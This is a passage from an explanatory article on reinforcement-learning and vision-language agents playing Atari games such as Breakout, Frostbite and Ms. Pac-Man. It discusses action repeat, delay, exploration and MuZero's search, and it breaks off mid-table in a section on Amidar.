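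Smaller changes in frame skip hurt performance less. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) reports slightly weaker results in Breakout with a frame skip of 8 than with 4. Researchers also have a reason not to choose the smallest value. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent loses something by not observing the skipped frames, but that having fewer decisions makes the task easier to learn, which can make up for the loss. In the Breakout example, the ball breaks a brick 60 frames after the paddle hits it, so the agent has to assign credit across 60 decisions at an action repeat of 1, but only 15 at 4.

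With a fixed action repeat, an agent chooses actions at the same rate throughout the game. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) let a version of DQN choose whether to hold each action for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. They subtracted a small amount of reward for every decision. This penalty equaled the average reward per decision of an ordinary trained DQN, so an agent that played exactly like DQN would end up with nothing. Across the Atari games they tested, the new agent averaged 3.6 decisions a second, compared with DQN's 12, and scored higher than DQN in 75% of the games.

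In Breakout, the agent roughly halved its decision rate early in training, when its decisions brought little reward, and raised it again as it learned to play. Orenstein and colleagues then followed one trained agent through a game. The first small increases in the ball's speed did not change its decision rate. The rate rose when the ball sped up further and again when the paddle shrank, and it fell while the ball was behind the wall. This was a single agent, but its behaviour fits the arithmetic above, because frequent decisions matter most when the ball is fast and the paddle is small.

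The team also varied the penalty for making a decision. Higher penalties lowered scores in Breakout, while in Pong the agent played well even when it made very few decisions. Both games have a paddle and a ball, so something else about Breakout seems to make frequent decisions necessary.

### Acting on an old screen

Action repeat limits how often an agent can act. Delay is the time between a screen appearing and the agent's response taking effect. Even an agent that acts 60 times a second can always be responding to an old screen. In most Atari experiments the delay is zero because the emulator waits for the agent.

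Game-playing agents can react much faster than people. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes fighting-game agents that reacted in two frames, or 33 milliseconds, compared with more than 200 milliseconds for a human. Agents trained with a delay of two or four frames could still become fairly strong, but performance dropped sharply at around six to ten. In *At Human Speed* (2018), Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum gave agents for the same game a human reaction time and added a learned model that predicts the present state from the delayed one. The resulting agent played effectively against professionals.

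This remedy should work well in Breakout. A human delay of 200 milliseconds is 12 frames, during which a ball drifting two pixels per frame moves 24 pixels sideways. An agent that steers towards the old position will miss. But the ball moves in a straight line, so adding 12 frames of motion gives its present position. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) presents a general result that if enough copies of a slow model run in parallel, the model is limited by how unpredictable the environment is during the delay, not by how often it has to act.

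*Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026), a work on robots, puts a bound on the loss. The robot plays its actions in blocks of k steps and has to choose each block d steps early:

loss from the delay ≤ ω / (1 − γ^(k − d))

Here ω is what the best possible agent would lose by choosing one block early. With γ = 0.99, k = 10 and d = 3, the total loss is at most about 15 times ω. If the ball's path is certain during the delay, both ω and the bound are close to zero.

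Agents do not always manage this in practice. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokhin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which each layer takes one game step to compute, so a five-layer network acts on a screen five steps old. They added shortcuts that carry newer observations past some layers, which lets the agent respond roughly to recent events and in a more refined way to older ones. The best design reached 96% of the score of an agent without delay in simple grid worlds, but only 52% in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games that includes Breakout.

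*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) moves the problem out of the simulator, using a robot that works a real Atari joystick and a camera that films a small screen. The game runs in the ALE on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, instead of an original console, but it doesn't pause for the agent. Displaying the frame, capturing it and moving the joystick take about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames, plus the time the network takes to choose an action. The network receives a summary of its recent actions along with the image, which helps when the effects of some of those actions aren't yet visible.

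The agent learned all six games the team tried, which included Pong and Ms. Pac-Man but not Breakout, in five and a half hours each. So a delay close to a person's reaction time did not prevent learning. In a second experiment, Javed and colleagues moved trained policies to another robot of identical design. Scores fell in all six games, most in those that need exact timing. In Pong, the policy still correctly moved the paddle towards the ball, but a tiny change in timing was enough to make it keep missing by a small margin. Performance improved in the two games where the team let the agent continue learning on the new robot.

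### Misreading motion with unlimited time

An agent can fail in Breakout because its information is out of date, because it misreads the ball's motion, or because it stops the paddle in the wrong place. AtariBench, the November 2026 test of vision-language models, removes the time pressure by pausing the game until the model responds.

Fu and colleagues chose 20 varied games that require a player to perceive motion and that a person can understand from a 30-second clip. Each model played every game ten times for 30 seconds, and a game that ended early restarted at once. With each query, the model received the current frame, clips of its last three turns and of the last three that earned a reward, and short text notices about points and lost lives. The software held each action for three frames, which the team describes as control at 10 Hz. That rate assumes 30 frames a second, and at the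 console's usual 60 it would be 20 Hz.

A model could commit to ten actions at once, but the best models committed to fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 27,938 queries over 200 runs, or about 140 per run. Each run lasted 300 actions, so the model observed the game again after about two actions on average.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked highest among the vision-language models, and random play ranked near the bottom. The agents trained on a single game won 14 of their 16 comparisons and had an average rank of 1.19. Their advantage could come from practice alone, since the vision-language models had only instructions and a few seconds of history. To find out what went wrong, the team asked the models questions about short sequences of frames, such as which way an object was moving. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the models, with their reasoning effort in brackets.

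| Model | Seeing objects | Reading motion | Choosing the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low) | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (high) | 88% | 93% | 98% |

None of the models that played the games got more than 74% of the motion questions right, and most did better at seeing objects. More reasoning did not reliably help. Models also misjudged motion during play. In one Breakout game, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then chose five moves to the right. Fu and colleagues had another model examine 300 turns from the 20 games. Of the 106 failures it found, 41 were errors about motion or an object's future path, more than any other kind.

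The models had all the time they needed, but they sometimes acted on an older frame instead of the current one. In 28 cases where a model had misjudged an object's position, the team asked it again with and without the earlier frames. The errors remained in 11 cases with the full history and in three with the current frame alone.

The evidence about precision is weaker. When limited to one action per query, Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.6 in Breakout, compared with 3.7 when it could choose up to ten. This fits the idea that choosing several actions without seeing their results lowers scores in Breakout. But it was the only significant difference among eight combinations of model and game, and eight tests at the 5% level have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive. GPT-5.4 Mini scored slightly higher in Breakout with up to ten actions, 3.9 compared with 3.4.

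GPT-5.6-Sol, which the team used to judge the failures, did far better on the questions about motion than the models that played, so newer models may have overcome much of this weakness. But GPT-5.6-Sol did not play the games, and a model that is better at telling where the ball is going could still stop the paddle in the wrong place.

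## Frostbite: building an igloo from many small steps

In Frostbite, which Activision published for the Atari 2600 in 1983, the player has to repeat one kind of move many times, then stop at the right moment and do something different. A Breakout player, by contrast, can eventually clear the wall just by returning the ball.

### The rules

The player controls Frostbite Bailey, who has to build an igloo beside an Arctic river and get inside before he freezes. Four rows of ice floes drift left or right across the river. According to the original manual, reproduced by Every Game Going, each jump onto a white floe adds a block to the igloo and turns the ice blue. Bailey can still stand on blue ice, but jumping onto it earns nothing. When all four rows are blue, they turn white again. The igloo takes 15 blocks, according to *JAXtari*. A door then appears, and the level ends when Bailey goes through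 it.

The temperature starts at 45 degrees and falls steadily, and Bailey dies if it reaches zero. He also dies if he falls in the water, and geese, crabs and clams can push him in. From level 4, a polar bear chases him. Fish are worth 200 points each. On level 1, a white floe is worth 10 points and entering the igloo is worth 160. Both values are multiplied by the level number up to level 9, then stay the same.

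The player has to time Bailey's jumps for when a floe is about to pass in front of him, and a version with stationary floes is much easier, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025). In Arcade History's *Frostbite*, the designer notes that Bailey can steer in mid-air and that hazards only hurt him when both his feet are on the ground. Pressing the fire button reverses the row of floes he is standing on, but removes a block from the igloo if it is unfinished.

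The order of the jumps matters as well. If each jump moves Bailey one row, the shortest route to a finished igloo takes 17 jumps. In the table, row 1 is nearest the shore.

| Jumps | Rows landed on | New blocks | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 40 |
| 5–9 | 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 80 |
| 10–14 | 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 120 |
| 15–17 | 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 150 |
| 18, then a walk | Shore, then the door | – | 310 |

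Only two of the 17 jumps land on blue ice, so even a player who always heads for the nearest white floe will build the igloo fairly efficiently.

The last row of the table is different because nothing earlier in the level gives the player points for going to the igloo, so an agent has to discover that the door is worth something. It also has to leave the ice, where it has earned all its points so far.

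### The Frostbite challenge

Lake, Ullman and colleagues made Frostbite well known among researchers with *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). They argued that people learn by building models of how the world works, while the neural networks of the time mostly learned to recognise patterns. They chose Frostbite as a test case because DQN had done badly at it and because they thought success required a "temporally extended plan".

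DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, which is almost 500 times the professional player's two hours of practice. It also replayed each frame about eight times from its memory, but still reached less than 10% of the human score. Later variants reached 83% with a better way of choosing which experiences to replay, and 96% with a further change to the network. These percentages are plain shares of the human score, not human-normalised scores, so random play's 66.4 points counts as about 1.5% rather than zero.

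The later variants also learned slowly. The one that finished at 83% was below 3.5% after two hours of play, at 19% after 116 hours and at 46% after 231 hours.

For comparison, two of the paper's authors, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game. The professional had averaged 4,335 points.

| Practice so far | Ullman | Tenenbaum |
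|---|---|---|
| About 5 minutes | 3,520 | 4,060 |
| 10 minutes (Tenenbaum: 10–15) | 3,510 | 4,920 |
| 15 minutes (Tenenbaum: up to 20) | 7,810 | 6,710 |

This was an informal test of two people who already had an interest in the game, and it compares single sessions with the professional's average over 30 sessions. But the six scores average about 5,100, so the result does not depend on one lucky session.

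Lake and colleagues also listed eleven new goals that someone who knows Frostbite could take up at once:

- get the lowest possible score;
- get as close as possible to a chosen score, such as 300, without going over it;
- beat a friend, but only just;
- survive as long as possible;
- die as quickly as possible;
- finish each level just before Bailey freezes;
- reach the furthest unexplored level, whatever the score;
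- look for hidden Easter eggs;
- catch as many fish as possible;
- touch every floe exactly once;
- teach a friend to play efficiently.

DQN would have to retrain for most of these, because its values estimate future points in the ordinary game. An agent that searches ahead with a good model could pursue some of them without retraining, for example by counting fish instead of points in the futures it simulates. This flexibility is a stronger argument for lookahead than the ordinary score is. The list was a thought experiment, and Lake and colleagues did not test any agents on it.

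Lake and colleagues also conceded that Frostbite gives DQN the sub-goals it needs to build the igloo, because each white floe earns points. This weakens the game as a test of planning. Without those points, DQN would have to act at random until it happened to finish an igloo and enter it. Lake and colleagues thought people could still work out the larger goal.

An agent can learn to build the igloo from frequent rewards, as it learns to return the ball in Breakout. But after those first 17 jumps, it must make one more jump and walk a short way to the door, with no reward until it enters. The points for white floes may even make this harder, because they teach the agent to go back to the ice.

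### What people already know

A reviewer of an early draft objected that people and DQN were not learning the same task. People come to Frostbite after years of dealing with objects, animals and other games, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. People never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn like a person also needs to be able to use earlier knowledge.

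The reply is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the gap between 924 hours and 15 minutes can't show that people have a better learning method, because part of the gap comes from what people learned before they started playing.

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) tried to find out which knowledge matters. They recruited people online who had never played Frostbite and compared their first-game scores under four conditions.

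| Condition | Players | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| Animals blurred | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Read the manual first | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |
| Watched another player first | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |

Blurring the birds, fish, crabs and clams made no significant difference. Tsividis and colleagues concluded that knowledge about particular objects did little to help beginners, and that people learn quickly because of more general expectations, such as that objects have stable properties worth finding out. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) reports that hiding some kinds of visual information in a different game raised the time people needed from about two minutes to more than 20, which also suggests that general expectations about objects matter a great deal.

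But the blurred version of Frostbite left the igloo, the floes and the water recognisable, so the experiment did not test the effect of knowing that an igloo is a shelter. That knowledge is probably the most useful prior knowledge in the game, because it suggests where to go when the igloo is finished.

Without help, beginners scored an average of 356 in their first game, close to where many trained agents get stuck. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 800, so a few of these beginners must have scored far more than the rest. Players who read the manual first scored five times as much. The manual tells them that a door will appear and that they can go in, but it also explains the floes and the hazards, so the information about the door may not account for the whole improvement.

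Beginners soon scored above 356. After about five minutes of normal play, they did as well as those who had read the manual or watched someone else, and people reached the professional's level within 15 minutes. That last comparison favours the beginners because it compares each person's best score so far with the professional's average.

Some of the same researchers later built an agent that learns a model of a game's objects and rules and uses it to explore and plan. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) reported in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* that the agent learned about as efficiently as people on 90 Atari-style games.

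### Why scores gather near 300

Quite different learning methods get similar scores in Frostbite. In SLM Lab's *Atari Benchmark*, which uses sticky actions, three standard methods averaged between 266 and 356 points over four seeds each in February 2026. Both agents in the 2017 FiGAR experiment also scored in this range.

Other agents score in the thousands. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) compares well-known learning methods with two very simple ones. Random search generates networks with random weights and keeps the best. A genetic algorithm starts the same way, then repeatedly copies the best networks with small random changes. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists scores for several more agents, some of which receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

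| Agent | Score | Training frames | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 191 | 1 billion | Such and colleagues |
| A2C | 266 | 10 million | SLM Lab |
| PPO | 284 | 10 million | SLM Lab |
| SAC | 356 | 2 million | SLM Lab |
| Evolution strategies | 370 | 1 billion | Such and colleagues |
| DQN | 797 | 200 million | Such and colleagues |
| Random search | 1,164 | 1 billion | Such and colleagues |
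| Double DQN | 1,683 | 200 million | *Exploration in Feature Space* |
| TRPO | 2,869 | 200 million | *Exploration in Feature Space* |
| Genetic algorithm | 4,536 | 1 billion | Such and colleagues |
| Dueling DQN | 4,672 | 200 million | *Exploration in Feature Space* |
| TRPO with novelty bonus | 5,214 | 200 million | *Exploration in Feature Space* |
| Genetic algorithm, longer run | 6,220 | 6 billion | Such and colleagues |

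The test conditions differ, so small gaps in this table mean little. STRAWe scored 8,074 points in 2016, which would put it at the top of the table, and Agent57 later beat the human baseline. Learning agents can now get a high score in Frostbite, but many standard agents still don't.

The scoring rules explain much of the gap between 300 and several thousand. Fish appear only on later levels, so an agent that never enters the igloo can earn points only from 10-point floes. It needs 30 landings on white ice, spread over all its lives, to reach 300. An agent that does get in earns 310 points for the first level, and level n is worth n times as much:

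15 × 10n + 160n = 310n

Without fish or any bonus for the time remaining, two completed levels are worth 930 points in total, three 1,860, four 3,100 and five 4,650. The professional's average therefore corresponds to about five igloos at most. An agent that learns to use the door won't stay near 300 for long, because the second igloo alone is worth 620.

An average can hide this jump. If three runs score 300 and a fourth scores 3,100 by completing four levels, the mean is 1,000, far from any run's score. DQN's 797 may be an average of this kind. *OCAtari* (2023), which tested software that locates objects on the screen, reports results for completed igloos, fish and crabs in games played by DQN, but not in games played at random. DQN evidently finished igloos and reached later levels at least some of the time.

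### Foresight, exploration, discounting or luck

Frostbite does not seem to require lookahead search. One of the random-weight networks from Such and colleagues' random search built an igloo in 17 actions, the same number as in the shortest route above, and went straight to the door. It then did the same on the next level and also caught some fish. It scored 3,620 points, and a median of 3,170 when the team repeated the test 200 times with a random delay of up to 30 steps at the start. The network was therefore not just replaying one memorised sequence, although the 200 tests contained only about 30 different openings if the emulator was otherwise deterministic.

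The network had the same architecture as DQN and chose each action from recent frames, without simulating what would happen next. DQN's network can therefore represent a good Frostbite policy, but DQN lacked a reliable way to find one. This is consistent with what Lake and colleagues say about learning speed, because a billion frames is more than 4,600 hours of play.

Better exploration helps, but not consistently. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* describes entering the igloo as a "level-end move" that makes Frostbite hard to explore. It compares two agents that differ only in how they explore: one with a novelty bonus scored 2,770 and one with epsilon-greedy exploration scored 1,394, though each had only two runs. A novelty bonus improved TRPO's score by a similar factor. But two other agents with exploration bonuses scored only 507 and 380, while Dueling DQN reached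 4,672 without one.

Such and colleagues suggested that the genetic algorithm succeeded partly because it explores in a different way. A change to a network's weights affects its actions throughout the game, so the agent might keep moving up wherever it is. That is much more likely to take Bailey off the ice and to the door than a few unrelated random moves. But evolution strategies, which also makes random changes to a network's weights, scored only 370.

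Discounting looks less important. Suppose a jump takes 10 decisions and the walk to the door takes 20. When the last block is in place, the door is 30 decisions away, and with a discount factor of 0.99 its reward is still worth 74% of its full value. An agent that has found the door should be able to learn its value. DQN also reduces every reward to 1, which could do more harm. If the 160 points arrive in one step, they count the same as a 10-point floe, and the floe is closer. The agent would then have to learn to enter the igloo to reach the next level or to avoid freezing.

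Scores seem to depend largely on luck and on what a method does after a lucky discovery. The network that scored 3,170 was unusual even for random search, whose overall result was 1,164. When the genetic algorithm finds such a network, it carries it into the next generation unchanged and makes altered copies of it. Evolution strategies instead adjusts the average of a whole group of networks, so one exceptional network has less influence. Making more use of lucky discoveries could also explain why DQN improved so much with better replay. The method behind the 83% result more often replays experiences that the network predicted badly, which would include a first trip through the door.

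None of these experiments tested that explanation directly, and the 2016 results suggest that luck isn't a full explanation. The LSTM had as many attempts as STRAWe, but its best runs averaged less than three igloos' worth of points, about a sixth of STRAWe's score.

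## Ms. Pac-Man: how much looking ahead adds

In Frostbite, a network that never simulates the future can build igloos almost perfectly. Ms. Pac-Man seems harder for such a network, because a player who always heads for the nearest dot can enter a corridor just before ghosts block both ends.

### Why the game seems to need foresight

The player steers Ms. Pac-Man through a maze of dots while four ghosts chase her. She finishes the maze by eating every dot, and loses a life if a ghost catches her. The maze also has four power pellets, each of which lets her eat ghosts for a few seconds.

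A dot is worth 10 points and a pellet 50. The ghosts Ms. Pac-Man eats with one pellet are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in turn. A pellet eaten while the ghosts are far away earns only 50 points, but one saved until all four are close can earn 3,050, as much as 305 dots. Waiting is risky because the ghosts may cut her off from the pellet.

Choosing a route also requires looking ahead. Suppose a corridor with no side exits takes 12 decisions to cross. One ghost is following Ms. Pac-Man, and another will reach the far end in 10 decisions. The way ahead looks safe when she enters, but the two ghosts will trap her before she gets out.

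Q-learning could still teach an agent to avoid the corridor without simulation. DQN's training would give the agent little incentive to save a power pellet, though, because it rewards eating a 1,600-point ghost the same as eating a dot.

### A search in three simulations

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the family of methods that includes UCT. It builds a tree of possible futures from the current situation, one simulation at a time. In recent versions a neural network guides the search with two estimates for each situation: a prior, which gives the probability of choosing each action, and a value, which predicts the future reward. Each simulation has three stages:

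1. Selection: starting from the current situation, the search repeatedly follows the action with the highest score until it reaches a situation it has not examined.
2. Expansion: the search adds that situation to the tree, and the network estimates its value and priors.
3. Backup: the search adds the new value to the rewards along the path, and updates the average for every action on the way.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, used this score in their agent MuZero, here simplified for small searches:

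score(a) = Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, or 0 if the search has not tried it. P(a) is the network's prior for a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all actions. The second term favours actions that have a high prior and that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is at a junction. The corridor to the left has dots but is about to become a trap, while the passage to the right is empty but safe. The network gives left a prior of 0.6 and right a prior of 0.4. Values run from 0 to 1, each dot is worth 0.1, and we ignore discounting.

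| Simulation | Score, left | Score, right | Path | Result | Average, left | Average, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Left | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | Left, then onward | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.3 | – |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | Right | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In simulation 1 the scores are tied, so the search takes the action with the higher prior, which is left. The first step left earns a dot, and the network gives the new situation a value of 0.3. In simulation 2 the search goes one step further and finds the trap, where the value is 0. This lowers the average for left enough that the search tries the other passage in simulation 3.

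MuZero chooses its real action according to how often the search tried each one. After three simulations, left still leads by two visits to one, even though right has the better average. The fourth simulation also goes right, and if later results are similar, right is ahead after five. MuZero runs 50 simulations per decision on Atari.

### How MuZero learns a model to search

MuZero learns its own model for such a search, although the emulator could supply the next situation at each step. One part of its network turns recent screens into a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. A second part takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third part estimates the priors and the value from any hidden state. MuZero can therefore search many steps ahead without producing images of the maze. The hidden state needs only the information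 that helps predict rewards, values and actions accurately.

To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, feeds in the actions it took and predicts five steps. The model is trained to match its predicted rewards to the real ones, its predicted values to the rewards over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows, and its priors to the share of visits that the search gave to each action.

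That last target lets the agent improve itself. If the search at the junction favours going right, the network learns to favour right at similar junctions. The next search then starts from better priors and can use its simulations for finer choices.

After 20 billion frames, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play, MuZero averaged 243,401 points in Ms. Pac-Man. STRAWe had reached 6,673, close to the professional reference score, with a tenth of the frames. MuZero still scored 230,650 when its games began from positions in human play, so it had not simply memorised an opening in the deterministic emulator.

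### A longer search helps less than in Go

Schrittwieser and colleagues ran several comparisons on Ms. Pac-Man and the board game Go to measure how much the search contributed, because the score alone does not show this.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* first replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, keeping the network the same size. The new agent learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score, matching R2D2, the best earlier Q-learning agent, which scored 42,282. The swap also removed the network's separate policy output, so the search may not account for the whole difference.

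The next experiment varied the number of simulations per decision during training. Agents trained with more simulations improved faster, but even six, too few to try every action once, produced an effective policy.

The last comparison changed only how long a trained agent searched before it acted. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent scored higher with search than without it throughout training. In Go, longer searches helped much more, and play kept improving even when Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed a hundred times as much search as in training. Across all 57 Atari games, the average score rose only slightly as the number of simulations increased to about 100, then levelled off. The agent also played well with a single simulation, which means following the network's first choice.

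Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the model might be less accurate on Atari than in Go. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) supports this explanation, reporting that MuZero's model learned better hidden states in two board games than in Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout and Pong, and that predictions became less accurate over longer simulations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that in Breakout, searching with the learned model did no better than the network's own policy, and failed completely without priors to guide it.

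An inaccurate model is only one possible reason. Another is that the network has already learned what its searches found during training, which would leave even a perfect search little to correct.

### Removing the search piece by piece

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated three uses of search in MuZero. Search can provide the targets the network learns from, choose the actions that generate training data, and choose actions when the finished agent is tested.

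The team included Ms. Pac-Man and Hero because researchers commonly think both require long-term coordinated behaviour. The other six tasks were three control problems with simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and Minipacman, a small maze game based on Ms. Pac-Man. The team trained ten agents of each kind per task. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

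One version looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets and otherwise relied on its network. Its median strength over the eight tasks was 46.7%. The table shows the results after the team added full search.

| Where the agent uses full search | Median of eight tasks | Ms. Pac-Man | Hero | Minipacman | Sokoban | 9×9 Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets only | 68.5% | 46.0% | 91.9% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 48.8% |
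| Actions in training only | 66.7% | 57.7% | 109.4% | 104.9% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Both | 90.3% | 92.5% | 100.3% | 96.8% | 88.1% | 55.5% |
| Both, and actions in testing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on Ms. Pac-Man needed search both to choose actions and to compute the network's learning targets. One likely reason is that an agent that acts without search gets caught early and rarely sees the later parts of the game, however good its targets are. An agent that uses search only to choose actions gets further, but its network learns less from what happens there.

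Search during testing raised the median Ms. Pac-Man score from 41,960 to 45,347, a gain of only 7.5% of the higher score. Individual agents tested without search scored between 33,780 and 49,256. In Go, adding search during testing raised the win rate against a strong amateur-level program from 40% to 72%.

Search during testing did not improve scores in Hero, the other game supposed to test planning, and the version of the agent that did best there did not use full search to compute its training targets. This agrees with the 2016 experiment, in which a network without memory or plans scored highest in Hero.

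### How deep the search has to go

Hamrick and colleagues then limited how far ahead the search could look during training, and tested the resulting networks without search. Searching deeper during training helped in Ms. Pac-Man, where the rank correlation between depth and score was 0.52 (1 would mean that the score always rose with depth). The correlation was 0.96 in Go, and Hero showed no reliable effect. In most tasks the differences in score were small.

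The agents also performed as well with a simpler search as with full MCTS in every task except Go. This search compared actions carefully only at the first step, then sampled later actions from the network's policy.

The agent learned Ms. Pac-Man well with only two simulations per decision. For this test, the team calculated the training targets from estimated values instead of visit counts, which carry little information after so few simulations. With two simulations, the search reaches at most two decisions ahead, or about an eighth of a second of play. That is far too short to cover the length of a corridor, so any information about later play had to come from the network's value estimates.

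The team also gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per decision at test time, compared with 50 in training. In Ms. Pac-Man, the extra search had no reliable effect with the learned model, but the score more than doubled with the emulator as a perfect model.

This suggests that a better model could still make search useful in play, but the comparison was not entirely fair. The agent saw only the last four frames, which do not show when the ghosts will stop being edible. The emulator stores that information, so a search that runs on it can find out by simulating the next few seconds. Hamrick and colleagues therefore warned that the gain might be larger than any realistic model could achieve. Their agents may also have made more mistakes for a search to correct, because they were far weaker than the original MuZero, which trained for more than six times as many steps and saw the last 32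 frames.

Even with the emulator as a perfect model, performance collapsed when the team replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn without using the priors. The network's value estimates seem to have been poor for actions the agent rarely took, and breadth-first search relied on those estimates.

### Why deep trees hurt in Minipacman

Minipacman keeps the ghosts and pellets of Ms. Pac-Man but uses a 15-by-19 grid and builds a new maze for every game. Deeper search trees lowered the agents' scores, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between depth and score.

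This may be because the ghosts usually move towards the player but sometimes move at random, while MuZero's model predicts a single outcome for each action. If a ghost has a 90% chance of following its predicted path at each step, the prediction is still right 81% of the time after two steps but only 35% after ten. A deep search would then spend much of its computation planning around incorrect ghost positions. Hamrick and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

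They used Minipacman to test whether search helps in unfamiliar mazes, training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and testing them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Search with the emulator gave larger gains, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but those agents still scored well below ones trained directly on the test mazes.

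### Foresight in training and foresight in play

Saying that a game rewards planning can mean that looking ahead helps an agent learn a good policy, or that the agent needs to look ahead each time it chooses an action. In these results, looking ahead in Ms. Pac-Man helps mostly during training, while Go also requires it during play.

For example, if the courier's two islands are the same in every game, it needs to search only once to learn that going right first collects all six coins. Its network can store that answer, and the courier can act on it immediately in later games. But if the bridges and coins change every game, the stored answer may be wrong, and the courier may have to search again.

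Ms. Pac-Man has only a few mazes, so stored answers should be useful, but this repetition cannot be the full explanation. Minipacman agents trained on an unlimited supply of mazes also reached 96.8% without search during play, so they must have learned rules that work in many mazes. Go may be different because a change in one stone's position can change the best move, and a general rule easily misses this.

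The size of the loss also depends on the measure. In Sokoban, removing search during play lowered the normalised score by only 12 points, but the share of unsolved puzzles rose from 3% to 15%.

### Longer searches and ghosts that do not wait

Later work has tried to make the search look further ahead. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds a network to MuZero that proposes macro-actions, called options, of up to three or six steps. The search can jump over a whole option in one step, and the agent can also carry it out in the game.

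To separate these two uses, the team trained a version that searched with macro-actions of up to three steps but always played one action at a time.

| Game | No macro-actions | In the search only | In the search and in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,696 | 4,762 | 4,952 |
| Frostbite | 3,183 | 3,924 | 3,641 |
| Breakout | 371 | 427 | 376 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, about 85% of the improvement appeared even when the agent did not commit to a sequence of actions during play. In Frostbite and Breakout, the agent did better when it reconsidered after every action, which the 2016 account predicts for Breakout but not for Frostbite. Longer sequences might give a different result, since an agent that could carry out six actions at a time scored 6,048 in Frostbite. However, each figure comes from only three training runs. The search also shaped the agents' training, so the table does not show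 how much it helped them choose actions during play.

The searches in Ms. Pac-Man were still short, although their average depth rose from about 15 decisions to 22, or from 1.0 to 1.4 seconds of play. About 95% of the macro-actions the agent carried out repeated a single joystick direction. Huang and colleagues explain that holding the joystick diagonally takes Ms. Pac-Man round a corner, so she can follow a winding route even when the agent repeats one action.

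The game waited while all these agents searched, an advantage human players don't have. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage in a different version of Pac-Man, where the ghosts keep moving during the search. The agent can search for one to four frames, with 32 simulations per frame, and a small additional network sets the length of each search. While it searches, the agent keeps moving according to its main network's first choice, and the search accounts for those moves.

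The agent's best score with a fixed search time was 2,149, at three frames. When it chose the time for each search, it averaged 2,370, about 10% more. Every version ran the same number of simulations per frame, so the gain came from timing, not extra computation. The agent usually acted after one frame when a ghost was close and searched for longer when the ghosts were far away. Muppidi and colleagues used a perfect simulator, and an agent with a learned model might gain less from longer searches.

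## Amidar: replanning, memorised routes and altered games

In Amidar, the player moves along the lines of a grid and scores points by covering them all, while enemies patrol the same lines. The player loses a life by running into an enemy. According to *JAXtari*, the enemies sometimes turn into chickens, which the player can chase and catch.

In the 2016 experiment, STRAW outscored the LSTM on Amidar but remained well below the professional's score. The preprint reports 2,223 points for STRAW, which is a human-normalised score of 31%, compared with 19% for the LSTM, using the usual reference scores of 5.8 for random play and 7,127.7 for a professional. Amidar matters more because Vezhnevets and colleagues published a picture of STRAW changing its plan in the game to avoid an enemy.

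### One dodge, step by step

The picture follows a trained agent through a short stretch of play:

| Step | Situation | STRAW's plan |
|---|---|---|
| t | The agent has covered the lines to the left and below | Head right, where there are more points |
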